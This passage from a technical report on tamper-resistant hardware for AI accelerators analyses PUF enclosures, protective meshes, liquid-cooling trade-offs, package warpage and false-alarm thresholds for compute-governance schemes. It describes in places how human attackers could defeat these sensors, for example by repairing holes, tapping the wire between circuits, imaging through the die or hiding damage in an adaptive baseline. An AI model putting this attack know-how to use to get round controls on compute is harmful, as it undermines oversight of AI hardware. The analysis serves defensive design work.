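Immler and colleagues calculate that an unrepaired 0.3-millimetre hole destroys at least 80 bits of their cover's secret. With repairs, a 5-millimetre hole destroyed 62 bits, and a 0.3-millimetre hole destroyed only about 28 at 3.46 bits per cell. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the missing bits would no longer be infeasible in the repaired cases. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency recommends at least 120 bits of security, so even the 80 bits calculated for the unrepaired hole fall short.

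Maringer and Hiller work out what a secure design would need. They use wiretap coding, which mixes the key with random bits so that someone who can read the whole PUF recovers the key and someone who can read only part of it learns almost nothing. The number of secure key bits per cell is at most

$$C_S = I(A;B) - I(A;E)$$

where $I(A;B)$ is what the undamaged device learns from a cell and $I(A;E)$ is what the attacker learns. If a noiseless cell holds three bits and the attacker loses 18% of the cells, the difference is $3 - 0.82 \times 3 = 0.54$ bits. A 128-bit key would then take at least 237 cells.

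Noise and the limited length of practical codes raise that number. In a realistic case with three bits per cell, Maringer and Hiller find that 128-bit security needs at least 459 cells, and that 1,400 are enough. They also show that an earlier implementation must either leak information through its helper data or be insecure in some other way. The 2019 cover has 128 cells, which seems well below what a secure design requires.

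The 1,400-cell result assumes that the hole still destroys 18% of the cells, which is less likely in a larger grid. The cover has 8 pairs of driven electrodes and 16 receivers, so a hole that cuts one pair and one receiver destroys $8 + 16 - 1 = 23$ cells out of 128, or 18%. In a grid of 28 by 50, the same hole would destroy 77 out of 1,400, or 5.5%.

To keep the share of destroyed cells high, each hole has to cut more electrodes, and finer lines would help. With the 10-micrometre lines possible in a package substrate, a 0.3-millimetre hole would cross about 15 lines in each layer. If each line belonged to a different electrode, the hole would destroy around two-thirds of the 1,400 cells. In the 2019 cover, a well-placed 5-millimetre hole cut just two electrodes in each layer. Weaving more electrodes together would complicate the wiring, and nobody seems to have built such a PUF for a package.

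### Reading the key while the device uses it

Petrie and Aarne raise three objections to PUFs. One is speed. Generating a key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds.

The objection is right about key generation, but a running device doesn't have to keep regenerating its key. Immler and colleagues' circuit reads the whole cover in 38 milliseconds without averaging, and they estimate that a fully parallel version would take less than 5. After start-up, the PUF acts as an active sensor. The device compares each new reading with the first one since power-on, which should catch slow changes, and with the previous one, which should catch sudden changes.

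A more serious problem is that using the key sends it along wires and into registers, where a probe or a laser might read it. A PUF with enough randomness to generate many keys would reduce the reuse of each key. But Petrie and Aarne note that this doesn't solve the problem, because the device must reuse a key every time it decrypts data encrypted with that key.

A better defense is to place the wires and registers where an attacker can't reach them without first breaking the PUF, so that the attacker finds only a wrong key. Maringer and Hiller identify the connection between the measuring circuit and the key generator as an especially weak point. An attacker who tapped one wire there could collect clean digital readings of every cell before the device detected the damage. The device would then lock itself, so the attacker would get only one set, but that may be enough if the hole made to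 reach the wire destroyed too few cells.

In a package, both circuits could be on the same die, with no exposed wire between them. They would still be open to optical attacks through the back of that die unless the PUF covered it. Such an attack needs a hole of about 5 millimetres, and in Immler and colleagues' test, a repaired hole of that size left 18 cells wrong. A PUF in the lid would not protect against an attacker who came up through the substrate, so the PUF has to cover every route to the key.

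The measuring circuit can leak the secret. In the 2006 coating, the capacitance of each sensor sets the frequency of an oscillator. Immler and colleagues warn that an attacker might detect that frequency and learn the capacitance without touching the coating. Their own circuit uses a fixed frequency. Tuyls and colleagues had also listed electromagnetic and power analysis among the attacks that still needed investigation.

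### Firmware that leaks once

Petrie and Aarne's remaining objection is to using a PUF to disable an accelerator. In this scheme, the PUF key encrypts something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. Damaging the enclosure destroys the key, so the firmware can't be decrypted. But every accelerator of the same model runs the same firmware, so one unencrypted copy, perhaps leaked by an employee of the manufacturer, could make all the disabled ones work again.

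Giving each device a different secret limits the harm if one leaks. Petrie and Aarne mention the tuned coefficients that an accelerator needs to work properly. If these differed enough between units, a copy from one would be useless in another. An attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could still calculate new coefficients, so varying them only helps if the procedure is harder to steal than the firmware, or if tuning takes a long time for each unit.

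*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a stronger version as one of the backup designs for its thousands of security blocks. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authority that issues licences has a copy. The block requests 50 of these bits at random and runs only if the reply is correct. After about 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. This would take about $2^{25}$ attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second.

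The proposal names PUFs as a possible source for these secrets. An enclosure PUF like the 2019 cover yields only a few hundred bits, far too few to supply secrets for thousands of such blocks, but its key could decrypt a stored table of secrets. Damage to the enclosure would then prevent the table from being decrypted, and a table stolen from one accelerator would not unlock any other. The manufacturer or licensing authority would have to guard its copies of all the tables, since their theft would bring back the original problem. The proposal's main design avoids that risk by checking licences with a public key and storing no secret in the chip. However, the blocks would then keep working after somebody broke the enclosure, unless the authority also required a report signed with the PUF key before issuing a licence.

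Leaked firmware is less of a threat when the PUF key is used only to sign attestation reports. The owner of a damaged accelerator could load the firmware and train a model, but could not produce a valid signature unless the key had survived or been recovered. An inspector would notice the missing signature and could examine the device. PUFs therefore seem better suited to exposing tampering while a treaty is still operating than to stopping an owner who has abandoned it.

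## Lidless packages and direct liquid cooling

A mesh or PUF that guards the backs of the dies has to share that surface with the cooling system. It would add a layer between the silicon and the coolant, where accelerator makers are trying to remove layers.

### The temperature budget

In a conventional liquid-cooled package, heat flows from the back of the die through a thermal interface material into the lid, then through a second interface material into a copper cold plate, and finally into the coolant. Because these layers are in series, their thermal resistances add up.

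Rubin's coolant enters at 45 °C, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The cooling company Frore assumes that the silicon may reach 95 °C, as Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* reports. That leaves 50 °C for the whole path, so at 2,300 watts the total resistance can be at most

$$R_{\text{total}} = \frac{50}{2300} \approx 0.0217\ \text{°C/W}$$

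If today's package uses all of this budget, any added layer forces the operator to reduce the power. As in the earlier estimates for a mesh in the lid, the heat is assumed to leave evenly through 1,600 square millimetres of compute die. A separate mesh plate also needs an extra joint. The patent-analytics firm Patsnap gives conductivities of 3 to 6 W/m·K for polymer interface materials and resistances of 0.01 to 0.025 °C·cm²/W for liquid metal.

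| Added between die and cooler | Extra temperature at 2,300 W | Power that fits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic mesh, 25 µm at 0.2 W/m·K | 180 °C | 500 W |
| Ceramic mesh plate, 100 µm at 170 W/m·K, no extra joint | 0.8 °C | 2,260 W |
| The same plate with a liquid-metal joint | 2–4 °C | 2,110–2,200 W |
| The same plate with a polymer joint, 50 µm at 5 W/m·K | 15 °C | 1,760 W |

The joint impedes cooling more than the ceramic does. Even with the polymer joint, the accelerator would still be usable, since NVIDIA offers an 1,800-watt setting for Rubin and considers it the most efficient, according to Chu and colleagues. The cooling penalty would be larger above the busiest circuits. Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025) puts peak heat flow in AI chips at about 1,000 watts per square centimetre, seven times the average in this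 example, although some of that heat spreads sideways before it reaches the mesh.

Frore estimates that cooling Rubin by 10 °C would raise its output of generated text by about 15%. At that rate, running 4 °C hotter would reduce output by roughly 6%. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level support. Frore sells coolers and its estimate comes from a model, so the true loss may be smaller, but a mesh above the dies would probably still reduce output too much for buyers to adopt it unprompted.

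### Lidded and lidless accelerators

NVIDIA's B200 and B300 have a lid, according to Chu and colleagues, as Rubin does. The evidence for the B200 is slightly inconsistent, because Lenovo's service guide *Remove a rear B200 GPU* warns technicians about delicate components "around the die". That phrase would make more sense for a bare die, but it may just be loose wording.

*Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) shows that Google's TPUv3 accelerator had a lid and that its successor, the TPUv4, did not. The TPUv4's cold plate has a pedestal that touches the bare silicon. According to *Electronics Cooling*, high-power AI chips have usually been lidless in recent years, with a stiffener ring around the edge, though Blackwell and Rubin appear to be exceptions.

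TSMC measured how a lid affects cooling, using a test package with heaters in place of working processors (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). With water at 40 °C flowing at 1 to 2 litres per minute, the package could dissipate 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts with a lid and 2.5 to 3.0 without one. If the same temperature limit applied to both, the lid and its extra joint made up about a quarter of the total thermal resistance. A quarter of Rubin's 50 °C budget is about 12 °C. In Frore's model, removing Rubin's lid gains up to 20 °C, which improves output per watt by up to 35%.

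Some cloud operators are exploring removing package lids for direct liquid cooling, despite the risk of cracking the bridges between the dies. This is a problem for a governance scheme that relies on a sealed lid, because a missing lid is no longer evidence of tampering if operators remove lids for performance. The scheme would have to forbid delidding and compensate owners for the lost performance, or place the tamper-protection boundary somewhere else.

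### Bringing the coolant closer

A microchannel lid has coolant channels inside it, so it replaces the separate lid and cold plate and eliminates the joint between them. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* describes it as the next generation of liquid cooling. No maker appears to have announced a shipping accelerator that uses one. Rubin's announced design keeps a separate cold plate, with channels 100 micrometres apart, down from 150.

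Other designs eliminate the interface material as well, because it limits the benefit of faster coolant flow. TSMC formed tiny silicon pillars on the backs of the dies in its test package and ran water between them. The package dissipated 4 kilowatts at 4 litres per minute and 5.3 kilowatts at 8 litres per minute. Microsoft etched channels into the silicon of a working NVIDIA GH200 and cut the thermal resistance between the GPU and the incoming coolant by 51–60%. For the HBM, the reduction was only 27–37%, because a conventional cold plate still cooled it.

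Direct liquid cooling can leave a package unsealed. Electronics Cooling describes a metal manifold, made to fit NVIDIA's older V100, that sprays coolant straight onto the dies. Screws hold the manifold and its rubber O-ring against the stiffener, so anyone who undoes them can expose the bare silicon.

### Cold plates come off in normal service

In Lenovo's guide, the technician removes the cold plate to replace a B200. Four screws hold the plate in place, and an extra screw built into it pushes it off the GPU if the interface material sticks. The technician then cleans the GPU with alcohol pads. Dell's *How to replace the GPU on a PowerEdge XE9640* also involves unplugging hoses and removing a cold-plate module.

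On a lidless package, this routine work exposes the back of the die to the optical and ion-beam attacks described earlier. It also gives an insider a legitimate reason to be at the hardware. Rubin widens the problem because a single cold-plate module covers two GPUs, their CPU, the CPU's memory modules and the voltage regulators. The memory modules are socketed so that technicians can replace them, but doing so presumably means lifting the plate off both GPUs.

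A defender could put the boundary in four places.

| Boundary | Extra heat at 2,300 W | Cost at repair | Opening it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh between die and cooler | 2–15 °C, depending on the joint | None for the cooler; a damaged mesh means a new package | Edges of the mesh |
| Sensor for cold-plate removal | Almost none | Someone trusted must approve each removal | Holes drilled through the plate |
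| Cold plate bonded to the package | Less than today | A blocked or leaking cooler means a new package | Coolant ports, and the plate itself unless it contains a mesh |
| Boundary outside the cooler | None with tubes; probably a few degrees with a heat exchanger | Nobody can service anything inside | Coolant tubes |

### A mesh under a removable cooler

A mesh between the die and the cooler allows ordinary servicing, but in a lidless package technicians would scrape and wipe the mesh itself. It would therefore need a tough coating, which adds more thermal resistance. An owner could also study the mesh whenever the cold plate was off, without leaving any sign.

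Soldering the mesh plate to the die would make the plate harder to remove and give the joint low thermal resistance. Patsnap describes a Tesla patent for soldering a heat spreader to a die. The solder melts at a lower temperature than the joints to the circuit board, so that assembling one doesn't disturb the other. But an attacker could then use heat to release the plate while the package stayed on its board. A security design would need a solder with a higher melting point, or a temperature sensor that still works when the accelerator is off.

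### Detecting that the cold plate has moved

Hardware security modules, the sealed computers that hold keys for banks and web services, already monitor access to their cooling parts. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* says that its module records a tamper event when someone lifts the lid or opens the fan bay. Customers can clean the air filter in front of the bay without triggering an alarm, but Thales discourages them from replacing the fans without good reason. An accelerator could likewise keep its filters and hoses outside the tamper boundary and its cold plate inside. It could also use existing wiring, since the cold plates in Lenovo's server already have a leak sensor with its own cable.

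A running accelerator hardly needs a special sensor to detect that its cold plate has been lifted. Bare compute dies 0.7 millimetres thick have a heat capacity of about 1.8 joules per degree, so at 2,300 watts without cooling they would heat up by more than 1,000 °C per second. Temperature sensors on the dies would detect the rise within milliseconds. An attacker would therefore switch the accelerator off before lifting the plate.

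At the next start-up, the accelerator could run a known load and calculate its thermal resistance from the temperature rise. This would reveal a missing or badly fitted plate, but not one that a technician or an attacker had removed and carefully refitted. Detecting a past removal requires a feature that removal changes. For example, electrodes around the rim of the plate could face electrodes on the package, with the capacitance between them forming part of a PUF. Refitting the plate to within a few micrometres would be difficult, so the key would change. However, heating and vibration also shift the plate, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a PUF would survive normal use.

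Each legitimate removal of a plate would need approval and a new enrolment. If technicians each year removed the plates of 2% of the accelerators in a cluster of 16,000, the cluster would need 320 approvals a year. A removal sensor also doesn't detect drilling through the plate, so it can only supplement a mesh.

### A cold plate as part of the seal

Bonding the cold plate permanently to the package is the only option that improves cooling. HP and NVIDIA are developing a silicon cold plate that bonds directly to the GPU. Cumbie (2025), in *Embedded Microfluidic Cooling for Nextgen High-Power Server Architectures*, reports that it has run in a live Hopper server and gives a target of 0.01 °C per watt from the chip's surface to the incoming coolant. At 2,300 watts that is a rise of 23 °C, less than half of the 50 °C budget. The saving would be several times the temperature rise added by a ceramic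 or silicon mesh. Adeia's *RapidCool* describes a similar product that is attached to the package before board assembly, so a manufacturer could finish the seal before the owner received the accelerator.

Bonding alone isn't enough, because silicon cold plates transmit infrared light, although copper ones block it. Coolant channels in a silicon plate would distort an image taken through it, and a metal bond layer would block the image, but a defender should test either effect before relying on it. Silicon has the advantage that manufacturers can build fine copper lines into it, as in Nagata and Miki's protective slab. Combining such lines with coolant channels in one slab looks like the most promising way to protect the top of a lidless package, though no prototype seems to exist.

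The drawback is that a fault in the cooler becomes a fault in the package. In six months of testing, Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations. The blockage rate fell over time, and the channels showed no measurable erosion. HP's plate can use the 25-micrometre filters found in standard cooling systems, but may need finer ones. TSMC had to develop new sealants to keep the coolant in as the package heated and bent. These results are encouraging for reliability, but none covers the several years an accelerator spends in service.

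Most tools cannot get in through the ports because the channels behind them are thinner than a human hair. However, the owner chooses what flows through the channels, and a liquid that dissolves silicon or copper could thin the barrier from inside. Some of the sensing lines would therefore have to run close to the channel walls.

### Coolant through an outer boundary

The remaining option is to enclose the cooler along with the package. *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (Klum, Fairchild and colleagues, 2015) describes a patented partial version, in which a heat sink passes through a hole in a security shield and touches the chip. Removing the heat sink leaves the hole open directly above the silicon, so this design needs a removal sensor too.

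A full enclosure has more wall area to spread heat over. The plastic mesh that would make Rubin 180 °C hotter if placed on the dies would add only about 3 °C if placed on walls totalling 1,000 square centimetres. Most designs would not send heat through the walls at all. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the coolant tubes through the boundary behind a layer that lets liquid pass, or keeping a closed loop inside and transferring its heat to outside coolant at the wall. The closed loop has no opening for a tool, but it needs a pump that nobody can repair.

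Coolant tubes leave a large hole. A flow of 2 litres per minute at a little over 1 metre per second needs a bore of about 6 millimetres, which is wider than the opening an attacker needs for a sharp infrared image. Bends in the tube would remove the direct line of sight, much like the baffles behind the air vents of Entrust's modules, which *Physical security of the HSM* describes. A fine metal strainer across the tube could also act as a small mesh if a circuit measured its resistance. Rubin would need no air vents, because the platform is entirely liquid-cooled, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

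The coolant can also serve as the tamper sensor. The IBM patent *Tamper-proof electronic packages with two-phase dielectric fluid* (Campbell, David and colleagues, 2018) describes a sealed enclosure filled with a non-conducting liquid that boils on the electronics and condenses on a cooler surface. When an enclosure contains only a liquid and its vapour, the temperature determines the pressure. Air leaking in through a hole raises the pressure, and a detector triggers an alarm when the pressure differs too much from the value expected at that temperature. If someone broke in while the power was off, the air would stay inside and the detector could find it at the next start-up. An attacker could avoid this by working in a chamber filled with the same vapour, or by pumping the air out afterwards. The load on an accelerator also changes quickly enough to disturb the balance between liquid and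 vapour, so the alarm threshold would have to be loose, and a small or slow leak might stay below it.

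## Package size, warpage and false alarms

The silicon, resin and copper in a package expand by different amounts when heated, so the package bends whenever the accelerator starts or stops work, and any sensor built into it moves too. A tamper sensor must not raise false alarms over years of this movement but must still detect a small cut, which gets harder as packages grow.

### Sizes in millimetres and reticles

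Chipmakers measure large packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography tool can expose at once, which is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. TSMC's engineers use about 830 square millimetres. The reticle count normally refers to the interposer or to the silicon on top. The substrate is larger, and a tamper boundary has to cover all of it.

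TSMC (2026) says it is now producing 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 that would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*, a weak source, puts Blackwell at 3.3 reticles and Rubin at 4. Intel's plans are similar in scale to TSMC's, judging by a conference abstract quoted in Mujtaba's *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (2026).

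| Package | Timing | Interposer or silicon | Substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Granite Rapids-AP, a server processor | Current | not given | 70 × 105 mm |
| TSMC CoWoS | In production | 5.5 reticles | over 100 × 100 mm |
| TSMC CoWoS | 2027 | 9.5 reticles | 120 × 150 mm |
| Intel EMIB-T | In development | over 9 reticles | over 120 × 120 mm |
| TSMC CoWoS | 2028 | 14 reticles, about 12,000 mm² | not given |
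| Intel EMIB-T test sample | Shown in 2026 | not given | 240 × 240 mm |

The 2027 substrate has almost three times the area of the 80-millimetre square used for the example meshes above. Intel's test sample is much larger still, and Ahmad and colleagues noticed severe warpage in the one on display.

### The four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA originally planned to put four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks in one package for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. On 1 April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that production planning was based on two dies. Four would have needed an area of 7.5 to 8 reticles, which would have raised cost and significantly reduced yield. On 30 June, SemiAnalysis said that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version. The reported reason was "manufacturing execution concerns" (Shilov,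 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

Some reports blame warpage, a plausible but unproven cause. 龙's *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* cites Global Semi Research as saying that the substrate bent in several directions under the two-by-two arrangement of dies, so the dies couldn't make full contact with it. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* also mentions severe yield and warpage problems. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this. According to Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026), it did deny a separate report of a delay to the rack meant for Rubin Ultra and said its roadmap was unchanged.

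Size alone doesn't rule out mass production. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that more than 98% of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages are good. The difficulty seems to start at some larger size.

Mujtaba expects NVIDIA to make up the performance lost in the change by mounting two-die packages together on a board. Traffic between the two pairs of dies would then cross the circuit board and need encryption, instead of staying inside one sealed package. A smaller package is easier to seal, though, and a false alarm would disable only half as much hardware.

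### Why a package bends

Most materials expand when heated, by a fraction known as the coefficient of thermal expansion. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree and an organic substrate by about 16. At a distance $L$ from the centre of the package, a temperature rise of $\Delta T$ would move the two apart by

$$\Delta L = (\alpha_{\text{substrate}} - \alpha_{\text{silicon}})\,L\,\Delta T$$

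if both were free to move. For a rise of 60 °C at 50 millimetres from the centre, this gives

$$(16 - 3) \times 10^{-6} \times 50\ \text{mm} \times 60 \approx 39\ \mu\text{m}$$

*ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI accelerator, notes that the movement grows linearly with distance from the centre. It would be about 28 micrometres at the corner of the 43-by-58-millimetre interposer in TSMC's CoWoS-L test package, and about 60 micrometres at the corner of a square 14-reticle interposer.

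In practice, solder and underfill hold the layers together. A solder joint 90 micrometres tall would have to lean by 39 micrometres to absorb the whole difference. Instead, the joints deform a little and the package bends, like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat, which is called warpage. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) warns that too much warpage can crack chiplets, deform the substrate and push parts out of alignment.

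*2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues) reports measured warpage for two layouts of a MediaTek test package. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee and colleagues) reports it for two TSMC designs. The signs in the table show the direction of the bend where the source states it.

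| Test package | Size | Warpage at room temperature | Warpage at 240–250 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, eight HBM stacks | 85 × 85 mm | −198 µm | +153 µm |
| MediaTek, four HBM stacks and four dummy dies | 85 × 85 mm | −250 µm | +173 µm |
| TSMC with lid | 91 × 91 mm | 65 µm | about 150 µm |
| TSMC with stiffener ring | 91 × 91 mm | under 200 µm | under 120 µm |

The first package moved by 351 micrometres between 25 and 250 °C. If it bent at a constant rate over that range, a 60 °C rise in service would move its centre by roughly 94 micrometres relative to its edges. The true figure could be quite different, because resins soften as they heat and a cold plate presses on the package. But even a third of that movement would be a problem for the cold-plate sensor suggested in the previous section, which relies on gaps staying constant to within a few micrometres.

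A mesh could change how the package bends. In the MediaTek package, replacing four HBM stacks with plain silicon dies increased warpage by 27% at room temperature and 13% at 250 °C. A ceramic mesh plate over the compute dies would be a larger change, so the manufacturer would have to retest the whole package. Manufacturers seem to have little warpage margin for such additions. Mujtaba relays rumours that Rubin's two-piece lid failed its warpage requirements in volume production and that NVIDIA switched to a single piece.

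A glass-core substrate could help. Ahmad and colleagues report that two packaging companies measured 30–40% less warpage in glass-core substrates than in organic ones. However, glass packages failed every part of another test until the manufacturer coated their edges.

### Strain on traces, adhesive and underfill

A difference of 39 micrometres over 50 millimetres is a strain of 0.078%. Stretching a metal trace makes it longer and thinner, so its resistance rises by about twice that percentage. For the 360-ohm example mesh, the rise is about 0.6 ohms, or ten times the effect of bypassing 5 millimetres of one line. Two traces side by side stretch almost equally, so comparing them removes most of this error. The comparison is least reliable near the corners of the interposer, where strain changes sharply over short distances.

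Adhesive under a copper lid is under fairly little strain when the package heats up, because copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree, almost the same as the substrate. A ceramic mesh plate beneath the lid matches the copper less well. Aluminium nitride expands by about 4.5 parts per million per degree, so at 25 millimetres from the centre, a rise of 60 °C would shift the plate and the lid by about 19 micrometres relative to each other. The plate matches silicon much better, so a designer should attach it firmly to the dies and use a soft joint between the plate and the lid. The electrical contacts at the rim also need some spring, since bending can open the seam there.

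Underfill is the part most likely to crack. After 200 thermal cycles, Yip and colleagues found cracks at the interposer's corners in the layout with dummy dies, mainly where the solder joints were too short. A crack in a sensing underfill would open a thin gap and lower the measured capacitance. The accelerator might still work normally, but its tamper sensor would give the same signal as if someone had removed some resin.

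### Causes of drift

Drift is a slow change in a sensor's reading when nobody has tampered with it. It has several causes, some of which leave permanent changes.

| Cause | What happens | Effect on a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Power cycling | Traces and joints stretch and relax each time the load changes | Resistance creeps up, and a line may eventually break |
| Humidity | Resin absorbs water and swells | Capacitance rises, then mostly recovers on drying |
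| Creep | Solder and adhesive slowly deform under a steady load | Gaps widen and pressed contacts loosen |
| Cracks | Resin splits or separates from silicon | A sudden change, much like a cut |
| Electromigration | Current gradually moves metal atoms along a wire | Resistance rises at narrow points |
| Rework | A technician heats the package to melt its solder | A permanent shift within minutes |
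| Shipping | The package goes through cold, vibration and damp air | A shift while the sensor is off |

Electromigration should matter least for a mesh. A current of 1 milliampere through a copper line 100 micrometres wide and 15 micrometres thick produces a current density of 67 amperes per square centimetre, more than a thousand times below the densities that wear out copper wires on chips. Electromigration is a greater concern for a sensor that monitors the accelerator's power connections.

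The packaging plant can record a sensor's normal reading, but that reading shifts when a server maker heats the package to around 245 °C to solder it to a board. Either the sensor has to tolerate the shift, or a trusted party has to record a new reading at the board factory.

Thermal interface materials age too. Ahmad and colleagues describe a test that kept two liquid-metal composites at 150 °C for 1,000 hours. One still covered 95% of the surface, but the other hardened, partly peeled away and covered only 75%. If an accelerator checks its thermal resistance at start-up, such ageing could cause a false alarm by looking like a badly refitted cold plate.

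Temperature can also change quickly enough to distort a single scan. In a comparison by the chipmaker Marvell, an optical chip next to a processor warmed at about 10 °C per second when mounted on the substrate and at 120 °C per second on a silicon interposer. Scanning the capacitive cover built by Immler and colleagues takes 38 milliseconds. A sensor on the interposer could warm by more than 4 °C in that time, so its first and last readings would not be directly comparable.

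### What reliability tests cover

Manufacturers test packages by heating and cooling them repeatedly, storing them in hot, damp air, and baking them. The thermal cycles in this table all run from −40 to 125 °C.

| Test package | Thermal cycles | Damp heat | Baking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC CoWoS-L, 70 × 76 mm | 1,500 | 264 h | 1,500 h | No significant change in resistance |
| MediaTek with dummy dies, original | 1,000 | 264 h | 1,000 h | Failed thermal cycling |
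| MediaTek with dummy dies, thinner interposer and taller joints | 1,000 | 264 h | 1,000 h | Passed |
| TSMC with lid, 91 × 91 mm | 850 | 396 h | 1,000 h | Passed |

These cycles are harsher than normal use, so each one stands for several in service. A common rule for solder fatigue is

$$N_{\text{service}} = N_{\text{test}} \left(\frac{\Delta T_{\text{test}}}{\Delta T_{\text{service}}}\right)^2$$

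By this rule, 1,000 test cycles of 165 °C equal about 7,600 service cycles of 60 °C. Interruptions to the Llama 3 training run occurred at a rate of about 3,150 a year. If every interruption let the packages cool by 60 °C, the test would represent about 2.4 years of service. Many interruptions are probably too short for the packages to cool that much, but training also causes many smaller temperature swings.

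Hou and colleagues tested too few samples to measure how often rare failures occur. They cycled two samples of the lidded package and used one sample for each of the other two tests. If two samples are tested and both pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one package in 100,000 fails would take about 300,000 samples without a failure.

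A package can also pass such a test and still be unsuitable for a sensor, because reliability engineers look for broken or badly degraded connections, while the example mesh has to detect a change of less than 0.02%. There is even less evidence on tamper sensors themselves, only Immler and colleagues' tests of three covers and Staat and colleagues' ten-day test in a server. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for a tamper sensor in an accelerator package, or tested one over thousands of thermal cycles.

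### One false shutdown a year

Suppose a regulator accepts at most one false shutdown a year among 100,000 packages, and each package decides once a second whether someone is tampering with it. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm per decision is

$$p = \frac{1}{100{,}000 \times 3.15 \times 10^7} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}$$

If the noise in each reading is independent and Gaussian, the alarm threshold has to be about 7.2 standard deviations from the normal reading. At the threshold of 4.5 that Monfared and colleagues used for ChipletQuake, the same packages would produce about 11 million false alarms a year.

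Random noise alone is manageable. The capacitive cover makes 128 separate measurements, any of which could trigger a false alarm, but allowing for this raises the alarm threshold only to about 7.8 standard deviations. With averaging, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 femtofarads, so the threshold would be about 3.9 femtofarads. Losing a single crossing between two lines changes the capacitance by about 27 femtofarads, about seven times the threshold.

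Drift invalidates the calculation because it persists from one reading to the next. Averaging doesn't remove it, and it reduces the margin in every later decision. If one package drifts two standard deviations toward the threshold and stays there, noise of only 5.2 standard deviations will trigger a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm rises to about $10^{-7}$ per decision, or roughly three a year from that package alone. If the package drifts past the threshold, it will give a false alarm almost every second.

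After correction, the cover's temperature drift was below 1.7 femtofarads, which could be as much as 3.4 standard deviations of the averaged noise. A designer could raise the threshold to about 5.6 femtofarads and still detect a lost crossing. It is much less clear whether that threshold would allow for years of ageing or detect a carefully repaired hole.

Drift can also affect many packages at once. A failed pump heats every accelerator on the same coolant loop, so an average of one false shutdown a year could come from an occasional event that shuts down hundreds of accelerators.

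### Compensation, several sensors and graded responses

Compensation subtracts the change that a known cause should produce. For temperature, the corrected reading is

$$x_{\text{corrected}} = x - a\,(T - T_0)$$

where $T_0$ is the temperature at enrolment and $a$ is the sensor's measured response per degree. The thermometer has to be inside the boundary, or the owner could falsify its reading. Small errors also matter. A 1% error in $a$ would leave 0.7 ohms of the example mesh's 70-ohm change uncorrected, more than ten times the effect of a short bypass. Comparing paired traces first and then correcting what remains should work better than either method alone.

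Requiring agreement between sensors allows lower thresholds. If two out of three independent sensors must respond, the probability of a false alarm is about $3p_1^2$, where $p_1$ is the probability for one sensor. Each threshold can then fall from 7.2 to about 5 standard deviations. But warpage and moisture affect all sensors of the same kind, so the three should measure different things, such as capacitance, strain and thermal resistance. The rule also has a security drawback, because a hole that disturbs only one sensor no longer triggers the alarm.

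Requiring the same sensor to respond three times in a row would lower the threshold to about 3.8 standard deviations, again only if the noise is independent. It would also add two seconds of delay and would not prevent false alarms caused by drift.

A device can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. These thresholds use the same assumptions as before.

| Response | Acceptable false alarms | Threshold |
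|---|---|---|
| Record the reading and measure again | One per package per day | 4.2 standard deviations |
| Pause the workload and test while idle | One per package per year | 5.4 standard deviations |
| Erase keys or shut down | One per 100,000 packages per year | 7.2 standard deviations |

An idle test removes much of the electrical noise and lets the temperature settle, so it can clear a doubtful reading before anything irreversible happens. Most false alarms would then interrupt computing for seconds or minutes. The test becomes more valuable as packages grow, because destroying a larger package by mistake would be more expensive. Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages of the 2030s to cost around ten times as much as a high-end package from the mid-2020s.

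Graded responses also leak information to an attacker. An owner can test a practice unit to learn how much disturbance makes it pause. A device could reduce this leak by also pausing at random times.

### Hiding in an adaptive baseline

The obvious remedy for slow drift is to let the sensor's normal reading, or baseline, follow it. After each reading $x_t$, the device updates its baseline $b_t$:

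$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \frac{x_t - b_t}{\tau}$$

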